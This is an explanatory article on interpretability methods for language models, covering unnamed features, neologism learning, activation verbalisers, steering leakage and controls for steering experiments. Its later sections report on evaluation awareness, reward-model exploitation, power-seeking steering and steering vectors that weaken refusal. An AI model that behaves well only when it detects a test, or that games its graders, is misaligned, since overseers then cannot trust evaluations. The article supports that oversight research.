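People know what regret is, even though it is hard to measure on a scale. A language model may also use distinctions that nobody has a word for, and labelled directions and sparse autoencoder features fail on these in different ways.

Researchers cannot collect labelled examples of a concept until someone can describe it. A sparse autoencoder may still contain a feature for that concept, but the person or language model that labels the feature will have to use the closest human words.

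*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that is active on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. The label "violated expectation" roughly fits all four, but the feature might be inactive on a plot twist or a surprise football result because the model groups the four cases by something more specific. Someone who turned the feature up to get more surprising stories could fail without learning why.

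Languages often lack a word for a concept, and this is usually harmless. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, while English speakers add an adjective to "blue". The hard cases, if there are any, are concepts that no phrase describes adequately.

### Locating a representation and saying what it means

Pierucci and colleagues call such a case a xeno-representation. They write $M$ for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and $H$ for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are the rest:

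$$X = M \setminus H$$

Locating a representation and saying what it means are separate tasks. Researchers might know a feature's layer and decoder vector, which texts activate it, and what effects increasing its activation has, yet be unable to say what it represents. They can still run experiments on the feature without knowing its meaning.

To show that $X$ could be large, Pierucci and colleagues compare the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. Let $\mathcal Z$ be the set of all states that a model can be in at one layer, which they idealise as infinite. Every yes-or-no distinction, such as "the model is representing Paris", picks out a subset of $\mathcal Z$. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so one could number them all $d_1, d_2, d_3$ and so on. A classic argument by Georg Cantor then constructs a subset that no description picks out.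 Choose a different state $z_i$ for each description, and include it only if the set that $d_i$ describes, written $[\![d_i]\!]$, leaves it out:

$$P = \{\, z_i : z_i \notin [\![d_i]\!] \,\}$$

$P$ differs from the first described set at $z_1$, from the second at $z_2$, and so on down the list, so no description matches it.

Real models store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. A set of $N$ states has $2^N$ subsets, and one could in principle describe any subset by listing its members. But a layer with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has up to $2^{65{,}536}$ states, so for almost every subset the list would be far too long to write down.

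The counting is correct, but it doesn't show what a trained model uses. For a thermostat that reads a continuous temperature, there are also infinitely many sets of temperatures that cannot be described, but the thermostat uses only "below 20 degrees". Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most subsets are arbitrary cuts through the space, and that whether trained models represent anything outside human concepts is an empirical question.

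Another problem with the argument is that a model is a finite file of weights, so anything it computes has a finite description, namely the weights plus a statement of which internal quantity to read. No real model can therefore use a set that has no finite description. A xeno-representation would have to be something that researchers can specify in numbers but cannot relate to any concept they have, and counting descriptions does not show that such representations exist.

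### How far models share human concepts

There are good reasons to expect $X$ to be small. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then train them further on human instructions and preferences. Human categories are among the most useful regularities in that data. Researchers have found representations of many human concepts in these models, including truth, sentiment, place, time, grammatical number and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues agree that human and model concepts overlap substantially.

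But they suspect that the overlap looks larger than it is. Probes and contrasting examples can find only concepts that a researcher has already thought of, so these methods would produce a long list of familiar concepts whether or not the overlap is large. They call the puzzle a "Fermi paradox of distributional semantics", after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no aliens in such a large universe.

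This explanation works less well for sparse autoencoders and neurons, because nobody chooses their concepts in advance. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main function is about neurons in general, not a few hand-picked ones. Pierucci and colleagues reply that researchers still judge unsupervised methods by whether the results get readable labels. That is a fair criticism of published examples, and to answer it someone would have to sample features at random and study the ones nobody can label.

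Similarity between models doesn't settle the question either, because two models could agree on a distinction that people don't make. Some researchers hold that increasingly capable models converge on the same representation of the world. Pierucci and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Gröger, Wen and Brbić that found much weaker evidence for overall convergence, although models still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours.

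The best precedent for machine concepts beyond human ones is from chess, where Schut and colleagues reported finding superhuman concepts in the program AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, not from human text, which pushes language models towards human categories.

### A search that starts from the model

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for features that meet three conditions. Researchers can find the feature again in a defined range of contexts, intervening on it changes the model's behaviour, and attempts to describe it give weak or conflicting answers even though the feature itself is stable. The second condition requires, for a feature with level $Z$ and a measured outcome $Y$,

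$$P\big(Y \mid do(Z = z+\delta)\big) \neq P\big(Y \mid do(Z = z)\big)$$

where $do$ means that the researchers set the level themselves instead of waiting for texts on which it happens to be higher. They would compare the change with the effect of random directions of the same size, check that the text stays fluent, and test on different data from those used to find the feature. They also warn against assuming that a level of zero means the concept is absent.

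The first two conditions are ordinary good practice. The third is the weakest, because a feature can be hard to describe even if it doesn't represent a concept that lacks a human name. It may respond to several unrelated things, cover an odd part of a concept whose representation is curved, or have been labelled poorly. Whether people find a name also depends on how hard they look, and there is no agreed threshold for "adequate". Some candidates would probably turn out to have names, which would still be useful to know.

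The unnamed concepts that Pierucci and colleagues propose are hypothetical. They ask, for example, what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A halfway point between two activations always exists, but they stress that it matters only if the model does something systematic there. Even then, researchers would need to check that the state also occurs on ordinary text, because steering can push a model into states it never reaches by itself.

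### Teaching the model a new word

Another option when a concept has no name is to invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models have different concepts and need new words, or neologisms, to communicate about them. A good neologism would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise.

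Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They add one token $c$ to the vocabulary, start it off with the embedding of an unrelated word, and freeze the rest of the model. Each training prompt $x$ is a question followed by "Give me a $c$ answer", and it comes with one response that shows the concept, $y^+$, and one ordinary response, $y^-$. Training adjusts only the new embedding $E_c$:

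$$\min_{E_c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal L(x, y^+, y^-)\big]$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ falls as $y^+$ becomes more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to $y^-$. Minimizing the loss produces a single vector, much like a trained steering vector, but it enters the residual stream only at the new word and before the first layer. Because the vector represents a word, users can also negate that word or combine it with others in a prompt.

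The team then asks the model what the word means. To check the answer, they put it in place of the new word in the prompt and see whether the model behaves the same way, which they call plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between ordinary responses and the training examples that the replacement closes:

$$\frac{\text{score with the replacement} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{training score} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

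In an early, informal experiment, the researchers trained a new word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. One was "lack", which looked like a mistake. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training answers' average of 1.2. For example, Gemma's lack answer on how to make tiramisu listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added "Repeat." Asking for a lack answer also shortened responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never seen the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

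Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym, because it has the same effect on models as the new word but seems unrelated to people. They went on to test seven simple concepts, with 2,100 training examples for each. The longer descriptions in the table come from a questionnaire that Gemma answered about each word and Gemini condensed into a prompt:

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Most common synonym | Best synonym |
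|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers, and the longer descriptions nearly matched them on average. Single synonyms did much worse. Some of them may reveal little about what the model learned, because Gemma may largely have been describing the word whose embedding the new word started from. The new word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The new word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone",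 "isolated" and "single".

An odd request might also shorten answers regardless of which noun it contains. Among the synonyms for the single-sentence word, "text" closed 60% of the gap and "record" closed none, so the choice of noun matters. However, a fairly neutral noun can still have a large effect.

Plug-in evaluation also checks only the effect that someone measures. The description for wrong answers included instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters. This made the model's answers more wrong than the training examples, which explains the 127%, but it poorly describes what an incorrect answer is. According to Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post on this work, nobody yet knows under what conditions such self-descriptions succeed.

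All seven concepts already had human names, but another experiment came closer to testing an unnamed one. Hewitt and colleagues collected answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property that a computer can measure but people would struggle to recognise. With a new word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The method therefore works without a description of the concept, as long as there is a way to sort the examples. For an unnamed SAE feature, researchers could sort texts by how strongly the feature activates on each one.

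### Turning activations into text

Neologism learning explains a concept after someone has gathered examples of it. Other tools work directly from an activation and are designed to describe its contents in words.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

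$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|_2^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. On three Claude models, the texts allowed it to recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This is evidence that models share many human concepts. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, so the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning rather than in a code shared by the two copies. Some of the remaining 20–40% may be noise or detail that did not fit into the text, so that figure is not an estimate of the alien part.

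A good reconstruction can also omit an important concept. If an unnamed concept accounts for 1% of the variance, 99% can still be recovered from a text that leaves it out, but steering with that concept might change the model's behaviour a great deal. The training method also favours familiar concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first teach the verbaliser to write summaries in the style of another Claude model, and penalise it for drifting too far. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The measures that keep the text readable may therefore exclude concepts that English expresses badly.

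The texts also contain many false claims. Some quote sentences that do not appear in the prompt, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. A reader can check claims about the prompt by rereading it, but has no such check for claims about an unnamed concept.

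An intervention offers a partial check. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the text mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered with the difference between the two resulting activations:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

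The method worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". It lets people build a steering vector by editing a sentence, but only for changes they can put into a sentence.

Text can express combinations of concepts for which a sparse autoencoder has no feature. In one test from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated investigator had to work out why a Claude model behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate into recipes. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. Without access to the training data, investigators using the paper's tool found this motive 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for those using other tools. A sparse autoencoder had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate, but none for the motive behind them. The choice of layer also mattered,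 since the motive appeared in the tool's texts from just before the model's midpoint but not in those from two-thirds of the way through.

*Verbalisers* that answer questions, such as the one introduced in *LatentQA*, are less suited to finding an unnamed concept, because the user has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of similar tools by up to 10%.

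The Jacobian lens, from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, works through an activation's influence on later words. Its companion code, *jacobian-lens*, gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{unembed}(J_\ell\, h), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ measures how much a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the final activations, averaged over many prompts and over current and later tokens. The unembedding step turns the result into a ranked list of tokens. Unlike the logit lens, this method accounts for the layers between $\ell$ and the final layer.

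The averaging can hide a concept completely. If a feature raises the score of "yes" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its average effect is zero and "yes" will not appear on the list, although steering with the feature changes the score every time. Some token positions also corrupt the average with noise, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates*. They now group similar activations, compute a matrix for each group and largely discard the groups that give poor results. This improves the readout, but the output is still a list of tokens, so the lens is best at finding concepts the model is disposed to put into words.

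Developers have a growing need for tools that read activations. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason for Anthropic's change was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading what they write. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Natural language autoencoders were not ready for this in May 2026, when Anthropic called them too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training and warned that their explanations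 can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers try to confirm the explanations with independent methods before fully trusting them.

### Experimenting on an unnamed feature

Researchers can study a feature without naming it. They can record its layer, its vector and the texts that activate it most, then check whether it reappears in a dictionary trained with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose found that many features do not. Researchers can then run a steering grid like Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's and record what changes across a broad set of prompts.

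A broad search produces false alarms. If researchers measure 1,000 outcomes and flag any change that would have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, they should expect about 50 flags even from a feature that does nothing. Repeating the test for those 50 on new prompts should leave only two or three. Researchers can then describe the feature by the effects that remain, such as "makes the model choose a search tool more often", which may be enough for someone who wants that effect.

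Side effects are harder to predict when a feature has no name. Someone who steers towards politeness can guess that the model might stop correcting users' mistakes, and can test for that. With an unnamed feature, nobody knows which behaviours are related to it, or even which of its effects to call the main one. Standard tests of fluency, mathematics and refusal cover only what their designers thought of. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of a feature that makes the first and fifteenth words of a reply more likely to both contain the letter "a", and a model steered with it could pass all of those tests.

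## Checking whether a concept can be changed without changing others

An intervention leaks when it changes concepts other than its target. The easiest cause to fix is overlap between the vectors for two concepts. An intervention can also leak because the concepts often occur together in the training text, or because later layers use one representation for several purposes.

### Causes of leakage

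Suppose that the direction for formality is $u = (1, 0)$ and the direction for caution is $v = (0.3, 0.95)$. Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.3. Adding $8u$ to an activation therefore raises the reading for caution by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. To prevent this, someone can subtract the overlap from $u$ and scale the result back to length 1:

$$u' = \frac{u - 0.3\,v}{\|u - 0.3\,v\|} = (0.95, -0.3)$$

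Adding $8u'$ leaves the reading for caution unchanged and raises the reading for formality by 7.6, about 95% of the original effect. In general, the fraction of the effect that remains is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two concept directions. At a similarity of 0.9, only 44% would remain.

The correction holds only at the steered layer, and later layers may restore the link. For example, when the formality reading exceeds 5, a later unit might add the excess to the activation along $v$. On ordinary text, the reading stays below 5 and the unit does nothing. If both readings start at zero, the corrected push raises formality to 7.6, so the unit raises caution by 2.6, slightly more than the overlap did before the correction.

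A model can learn to link formality with caution from its training text. If formal documents are usually cautious, the model predicts the text better by assigning a higher probability to cautious words in formal documents. Balanced examples keep caution out of the steering vector for formality, but they don't remove the link from the model's weights.

Later layers can also use one representation for several purposes. A representation of "the user is a child" might lead a model to use shorter words, avoid some subjects and sound more encouraging. Someone who strengthens this representation just to get shorter words will also get the other changes.

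Vectors that start out different can also become more alike as they pass through the model. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to report when someone had added a concept vector to its activations. Between layers 28 and 41, the cosine similarity between the effects of 18 such vectors and a single shared direction rose from about 0.2 to about 0.75. A linear formula predicted the change at layer 41 almost as well in the original model as in the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning probably used a transformation that was already there.

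### A test with four known concepts

Measuring leakage requires knowing the value of every concept in a text, including those nobody is trying to change. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each is labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science.

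The team trained four types of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The first used the standard ReLU design. The second, Top-K, kept only the 128 highest feature levels. The third, SpADE, set each feature's level by its distance from the activation, which can capture more irregular arrangements of concepts. The fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learned from the difference between two sentences' activations, so its features describe changes. For comparison, the team used public dictionaries trained on ordinary text and linear probes trained on the labels.

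To make the task harder, the experiments also varied how often science sentences were positive in the autoencoders' training data, from no correlation between topic and sentiment to a perfect one.

The mean correlation coefficient measures how well single features match the concepts. For each concept value $z_j$, such as "past tense", Mueller and colleagues found the feature $f_{(j)}$ that correlated with it most strongly on the training sentences, then averaged the correlations on the test sentences:

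$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \rho\big(f_{(j)}, z_j\big)$$

Probes scored well above every autoencoder until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached 0.9. SSAEs and Top-K autoencoders scored highest among the unsupervised methods, and the SSAEs' score held steady even when the two concepts always occurred together.

Another score, disentanglement, shows whether a feature is informative about only one concept. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$'s importance that goes to predicting concept $j$, and there are $K$ concepts, it is

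$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

With four concepts, a feature that helps predict only tense scores 1, one that helps equally with tense and voice scores 0.5, and one that helps equally with all four scores 0. Completeness uses the same formula to score each concept by how evenly the features help predict it, and is high when the concept depends on a single feature. Two other scores measure how accurately a classifier can recover the concepts from all the features, and how simple that classifier can be.

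All the autoencoders scored high on every measure except completeness. A typical feature was informative about one concept, but information about that concept was spread over many other features too. Probes usually improved little after the first ten or so features, though with ReLU autoencoders they kept improving beyond that.

From these scores, Mueller and colleagues predicted that steering would be selective, and that it would fail mainly by not changing the target enough. To test this, they clamped the best-correlated feature for each concept value to five times its highest training level and added the reconstruction error back. Probes on the model's final layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. If $S_{ij}$ is the change in value $j$ when steering the feature for value $i$, the two scores are

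$$\text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j\neq i}|S_{ji}|}, \qquad \text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j\neq i}|S_{ij}|}$$

Independence is high when only its own feature changes a concept value. Selectivity is high when a feature changes only its own value. Both sums leave out other values of the same concept, since making a sentence more like news should make it less like fantasy. The table gives the average for each type of autoencoder, with the best single case in brackets:

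| Autoencoder | Correlation in its training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
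| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unintended changes add up to about 3.4 times the intended one. These changes are spread over seven to nine values of other concepts, so each value moves very roughly 40–50% as much as the target. At 0.84, the best average in the table, each value moves about 15% as much. The intended change was therefore usually the largest, but steering also shifted many unrelated concepts.

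Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main cause, because selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons. But Mueller and colleagues varied only the autoencoders' data and kept the language models the same, so the experiment does not test links that the models had learned from their own training text.

The choice of feature does not explain the result either. Arad and colleagues found that features that detect a concept are usually different from features that produce it, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with features chosen for their effect on the final-layer probes. These features steered more strongly but slightly less selectively.

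The probes were accurate on their own concepts and at chance on the others, at least for ordinary sentences. Clamping a feature to five times its maximum pushes the model's activations well beyond those that ordinary sentences produce, and milder steering might affect other concepts less. The sentences were simple and artificial, and the team measured changes with probes instead of reading what the models wrote.

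### Effects that add up and still leak

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. If the features do not interact, the change in a concept from steering both should equal the sum of the changes from steering each alone:

$$\Delta_i(f_i, f_j) = \Delta_i(f_i) + \Delta_i(f_j)$$

They tried five strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum level, and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. The $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder they tested. This held even when science and positive sentiment were highly correlated in the autoencoder's training data.

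Two features can change each other's concepts even when they don't interfere, meaning that their effects simply add when both are steered. Suppose that the science feature raises the score for science by 4 and the score for positive sentiment by 1, while the positive feature raises positive sentiment by 2 and science by 0.5. Steering both raises science by 4.5 and positive sentiment by 3, the sums of the separate effects, but steering the science feature alone still makes the text more positive.

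Two features have additive effects when each feature's effect is the same whether or not the other is turned up. Each feature can still affect several concepts, so finding no interaction between them is not enough to show that they are independent. Researchers also have to measure what each feature does to the output.

It might be possible to cancel additive leakage. If effects are also proportional to steering strength, combining the science feature at full strength with the positive feature at minus half strength would raise science by 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 and leave sentiment unchanged. Mueller and colleagues did not try this. Small interactions would hardly lower their $R^2$, because most of the variation comes from the large effects at high strengths.

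### Comparing a vector with random ones

A vector may change behaviour just because it disturbs the model, in which case many other vectors would have a similar effect. The usual check is to steer with random vectors of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, point out that vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. They instead scale each vector until it has the same effect on unrelated prompts $x$, measured as

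$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ and $p_{\text{steered}}$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

The main test used contrastive activation addition to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, in Qwen3-14B. The steering vector shifted the model's answer score by 4.23 on average. None of 320 random directions shifted the score as much, but one in twenty shifted it by at least 2.35, more than half as much. A moderate change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a vector works through the concept it is named after.

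A stricter control randomly swaps the positive and negative labels within each pair of examples and computes the vector again. Four of 320 such vectors had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had cosine similarities of at least 0.80 with it. Random swaps can easily produce such similar vectors. If every pair differed by the same vector $d$, any set of swaps would give a multiple of $d$, pointing either the same way or the opposite way.

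Among these vectors, the rank correlation between a vector's effect and its cosine similarity with the real vector was 0.94. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how similar the control vectors are to the real one. Some concepts pass all their checks. Vectors for switching from English to French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but no longer passed under slightly weaker statistical assumptions.

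### Removing a harmful component

Steering a model toward one trait can also weaken its safety training. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusing harmful requests, such as openness and self-awareness. The cosine similarity between a vector and the model's refusal direction predicted how much steering with that vector weakened the model's safety. Subtracting the refusal direction from the vector helped only partly, probably because refusal depends on more than one direction.

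Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead learn which direction to remove. They start with an ordinary difference-in-means vector $v$ and subtract its component along a unit vector $r$:

$$v^* = v - (r\cdot v)\,r$$

Training looks for the $r$ that best restores refusals of harmful requests, subject to two constraints:

$$\min_r\; L_{\text{harmful}}(r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{effect}}(r)\le\varepsilon,\;\; L_{\text{harmless}}(r)\le 0$$

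The constraint on $L_{\text{effect}}$ keeps the model's output close to what the original vector produced on prompts about the intended trait. The constraint on $L_{\text{harmless}}$ stops the model from refusing harmless requests more often than it does without steering. Training increases a constraint's weight whenever the current vector violates it.

Li and Kasneci tested three traits that can be steered well (accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness) on three open models. The original steering vectors made every model less safe. Removing one learned direction from the vectors lowered average compliance with harmful requests to below the unsteered level in both Qwen models and to within one percentage point of it in Llama. The improvement carried over to types of attack not included in the training.

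On average, the new vectors had 105% of the original vectors' intended effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama-3.1-8B and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. The largest drop was in steering Qwen2.5-14B towards a trait, where the new vectors had only about 75% of the original effect.

However, in more than two-thirds of the conditions, the new vector made the model refuse harmful requests more often than it does without steering. Few people would object to that side effect, but a selective vector would leave refusals unchanged. A small example shows how removing a component can strengthen refusal. Suppose the first dimension stands for the trait and the second for refusal, and $v = (1, -0.3)$. Removing the component of $v$ along (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which leaves refusal alone. Removing the component along the slightly tilted vector (−0.2, 0.98) instead gives (0.90, 0.18), which strengthens refusal.

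Li and Kasneci describe the harmful part of the vector as separable, but it seems to lie close to useful parts. When they dropped the constraint on the intended effect in one test on Llama, steering towards accepting correction lowered the trait's score by 1.3 points on a ten-point scale instead of raising it by 1.75. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 13 percentage points without the constraint on those requests, and by 50 without either constraint. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one made the model somewhat safer but more than halved the intended effect, while removing four or eight was no better than removing one.

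The method also requires examples of anything it is meant to leave unchanged. Refusal is easy to test for, but the vector will still cause any side effect that nobody has thought of.

### Changing what a model believes

Connections between facts make it harder to define a selective change. For example, the caracara is a bird in the falcon family. If a model were changed to represent it as an owl, the model should probably also represent it as having an owl's face and being most active at night. Changing only one of these facts would leave the model with contradictory information, but changing them all would affect much more than the chosen fact. Anyone who steers a model's representation of a fact therefore has to decide which further changes are consequences of the intended change and which are side effects.

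*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, reports a small experiment with this example. It steers Google's Gemma 3 models of several sizes with the difference between activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in a sentence about what a caracara is. At each steering strength, it counts how many answers to the question of what type of bird a caracara is contain "owl". It uses five simple Python problems to measure the damage to the model's other abilities.

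Small models had a range of strengths at which they said "owl" and could still program. This range narrowed as the models got larger, and the largest models had none because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The range also narrowed with size on a question about geography and another about planets, but only the three smaller models were tested on these.

Three questions and five programming problems are very little evidence, and the vector may have been poor. It was computed from activations on the word "owl" itself, so it may mostly represent "the last word was owl", much like the "primary" feature in Gemma. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly across layers, which would make them harder to override. Commenters suggested that moving a large model's activations in a straight line takes them away from any it normally produces, and recommended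 steering at more layers. One commenter, who steers by changing weights instead of activations, had seen no clear decline in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa ran a larger test with 150 factual questions, steering each model towards a plausible wrong answer. Averaged over six strengths, the original models gave that answer 14% of the time in Gemma 2 9B, 21% in Qwen 2.5 32B, 24% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and 33% in both Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. At the highest strength, 55% of Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. All five models were hard to steer towards false facts, and the two sizes of Qwen differed little.

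### Steering against awareness of being tested

Researchers now often use steering to suppress a model's belief that the current conversation is a test, and see whether its behaviour changes. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it behaves in use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did. Tests and real use also seemed largely distinguishable in the model's internal representations, although Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

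Steering can easily change how often a model shows this awareness. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports results for three models on 100 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Model | Steered away from awareness | Unsteered | Steered towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 0% | 22.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0% | 13.0% | 64.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 0% | 7.1% | 19.1% |

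The effect of steering varies between models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), steering raised a judge's score for stated awareness by up to about 0.7 in Olmo3-7B Think and up to about 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and steering strength.

Steering can also produce the wrong sense of a concept. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) steered Qwen3-32B towards awareness of being evaluated. In rare cases, the model instead wrote that its task was to carry out an evaluation. The researchers filtered out these responses because a count of responses that mention "evaluation" would have included them as successes.

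What a model writes may also differ from what it represents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a marker that tracks whether it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker on every dataset, while steering vectors had weaker effects. Stating that the model was in deployment also worked much less well, perhaps because a company can evaluate a deployed model. Removing the belief that a prompt is an evaluation is therefore different from adding the belief that the model is deployed, even though the two beliefs seem to be opposites.

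The main difficulty is interpreting a change in behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing the model's representations of testing, monitoring and pretending to be aligned made it cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions. There was little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Awareness of being tested may have been making the model more careful about misuse, or the steering vectors may have weakened refusal directly, as vectors for unrelated traits do in Li and Kasneci's experiments. To tell which, researchers would need to test how the vectors affect refusals in settings where awareness should make no difference.

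A related experiment shows how one vector can combine several beliefs. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* used 270 pairs of prompts to build a vector for whether a program or a person would grade the answer. In two of three scenarios designed to tempt a model into harmful acts, steering towards a program made the model behave worse and steering towards a person made it behave better. In the third, steering towards a program made it behave slightly better, and steering towards a person had no effect.

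A commenter on the post split the vector into one part for who does the grading and another for the grading criterion. The unsteered model scored 19 on a measure of power-seeking. The score rose to 33 with the full vector and to 42 with only the grader part, but fell to 13 with only the criterion part. A random vector gave 24, so small differences may be noise. The two parts seem to have had opposite effects, which one couldn't tell from the full vector's name.

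### Models that notice or correct for steering

Some models can report that someone has changed their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 learned from the prompt that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations. It sometimes correctly reported an injection and named the concept, such as "all caps".

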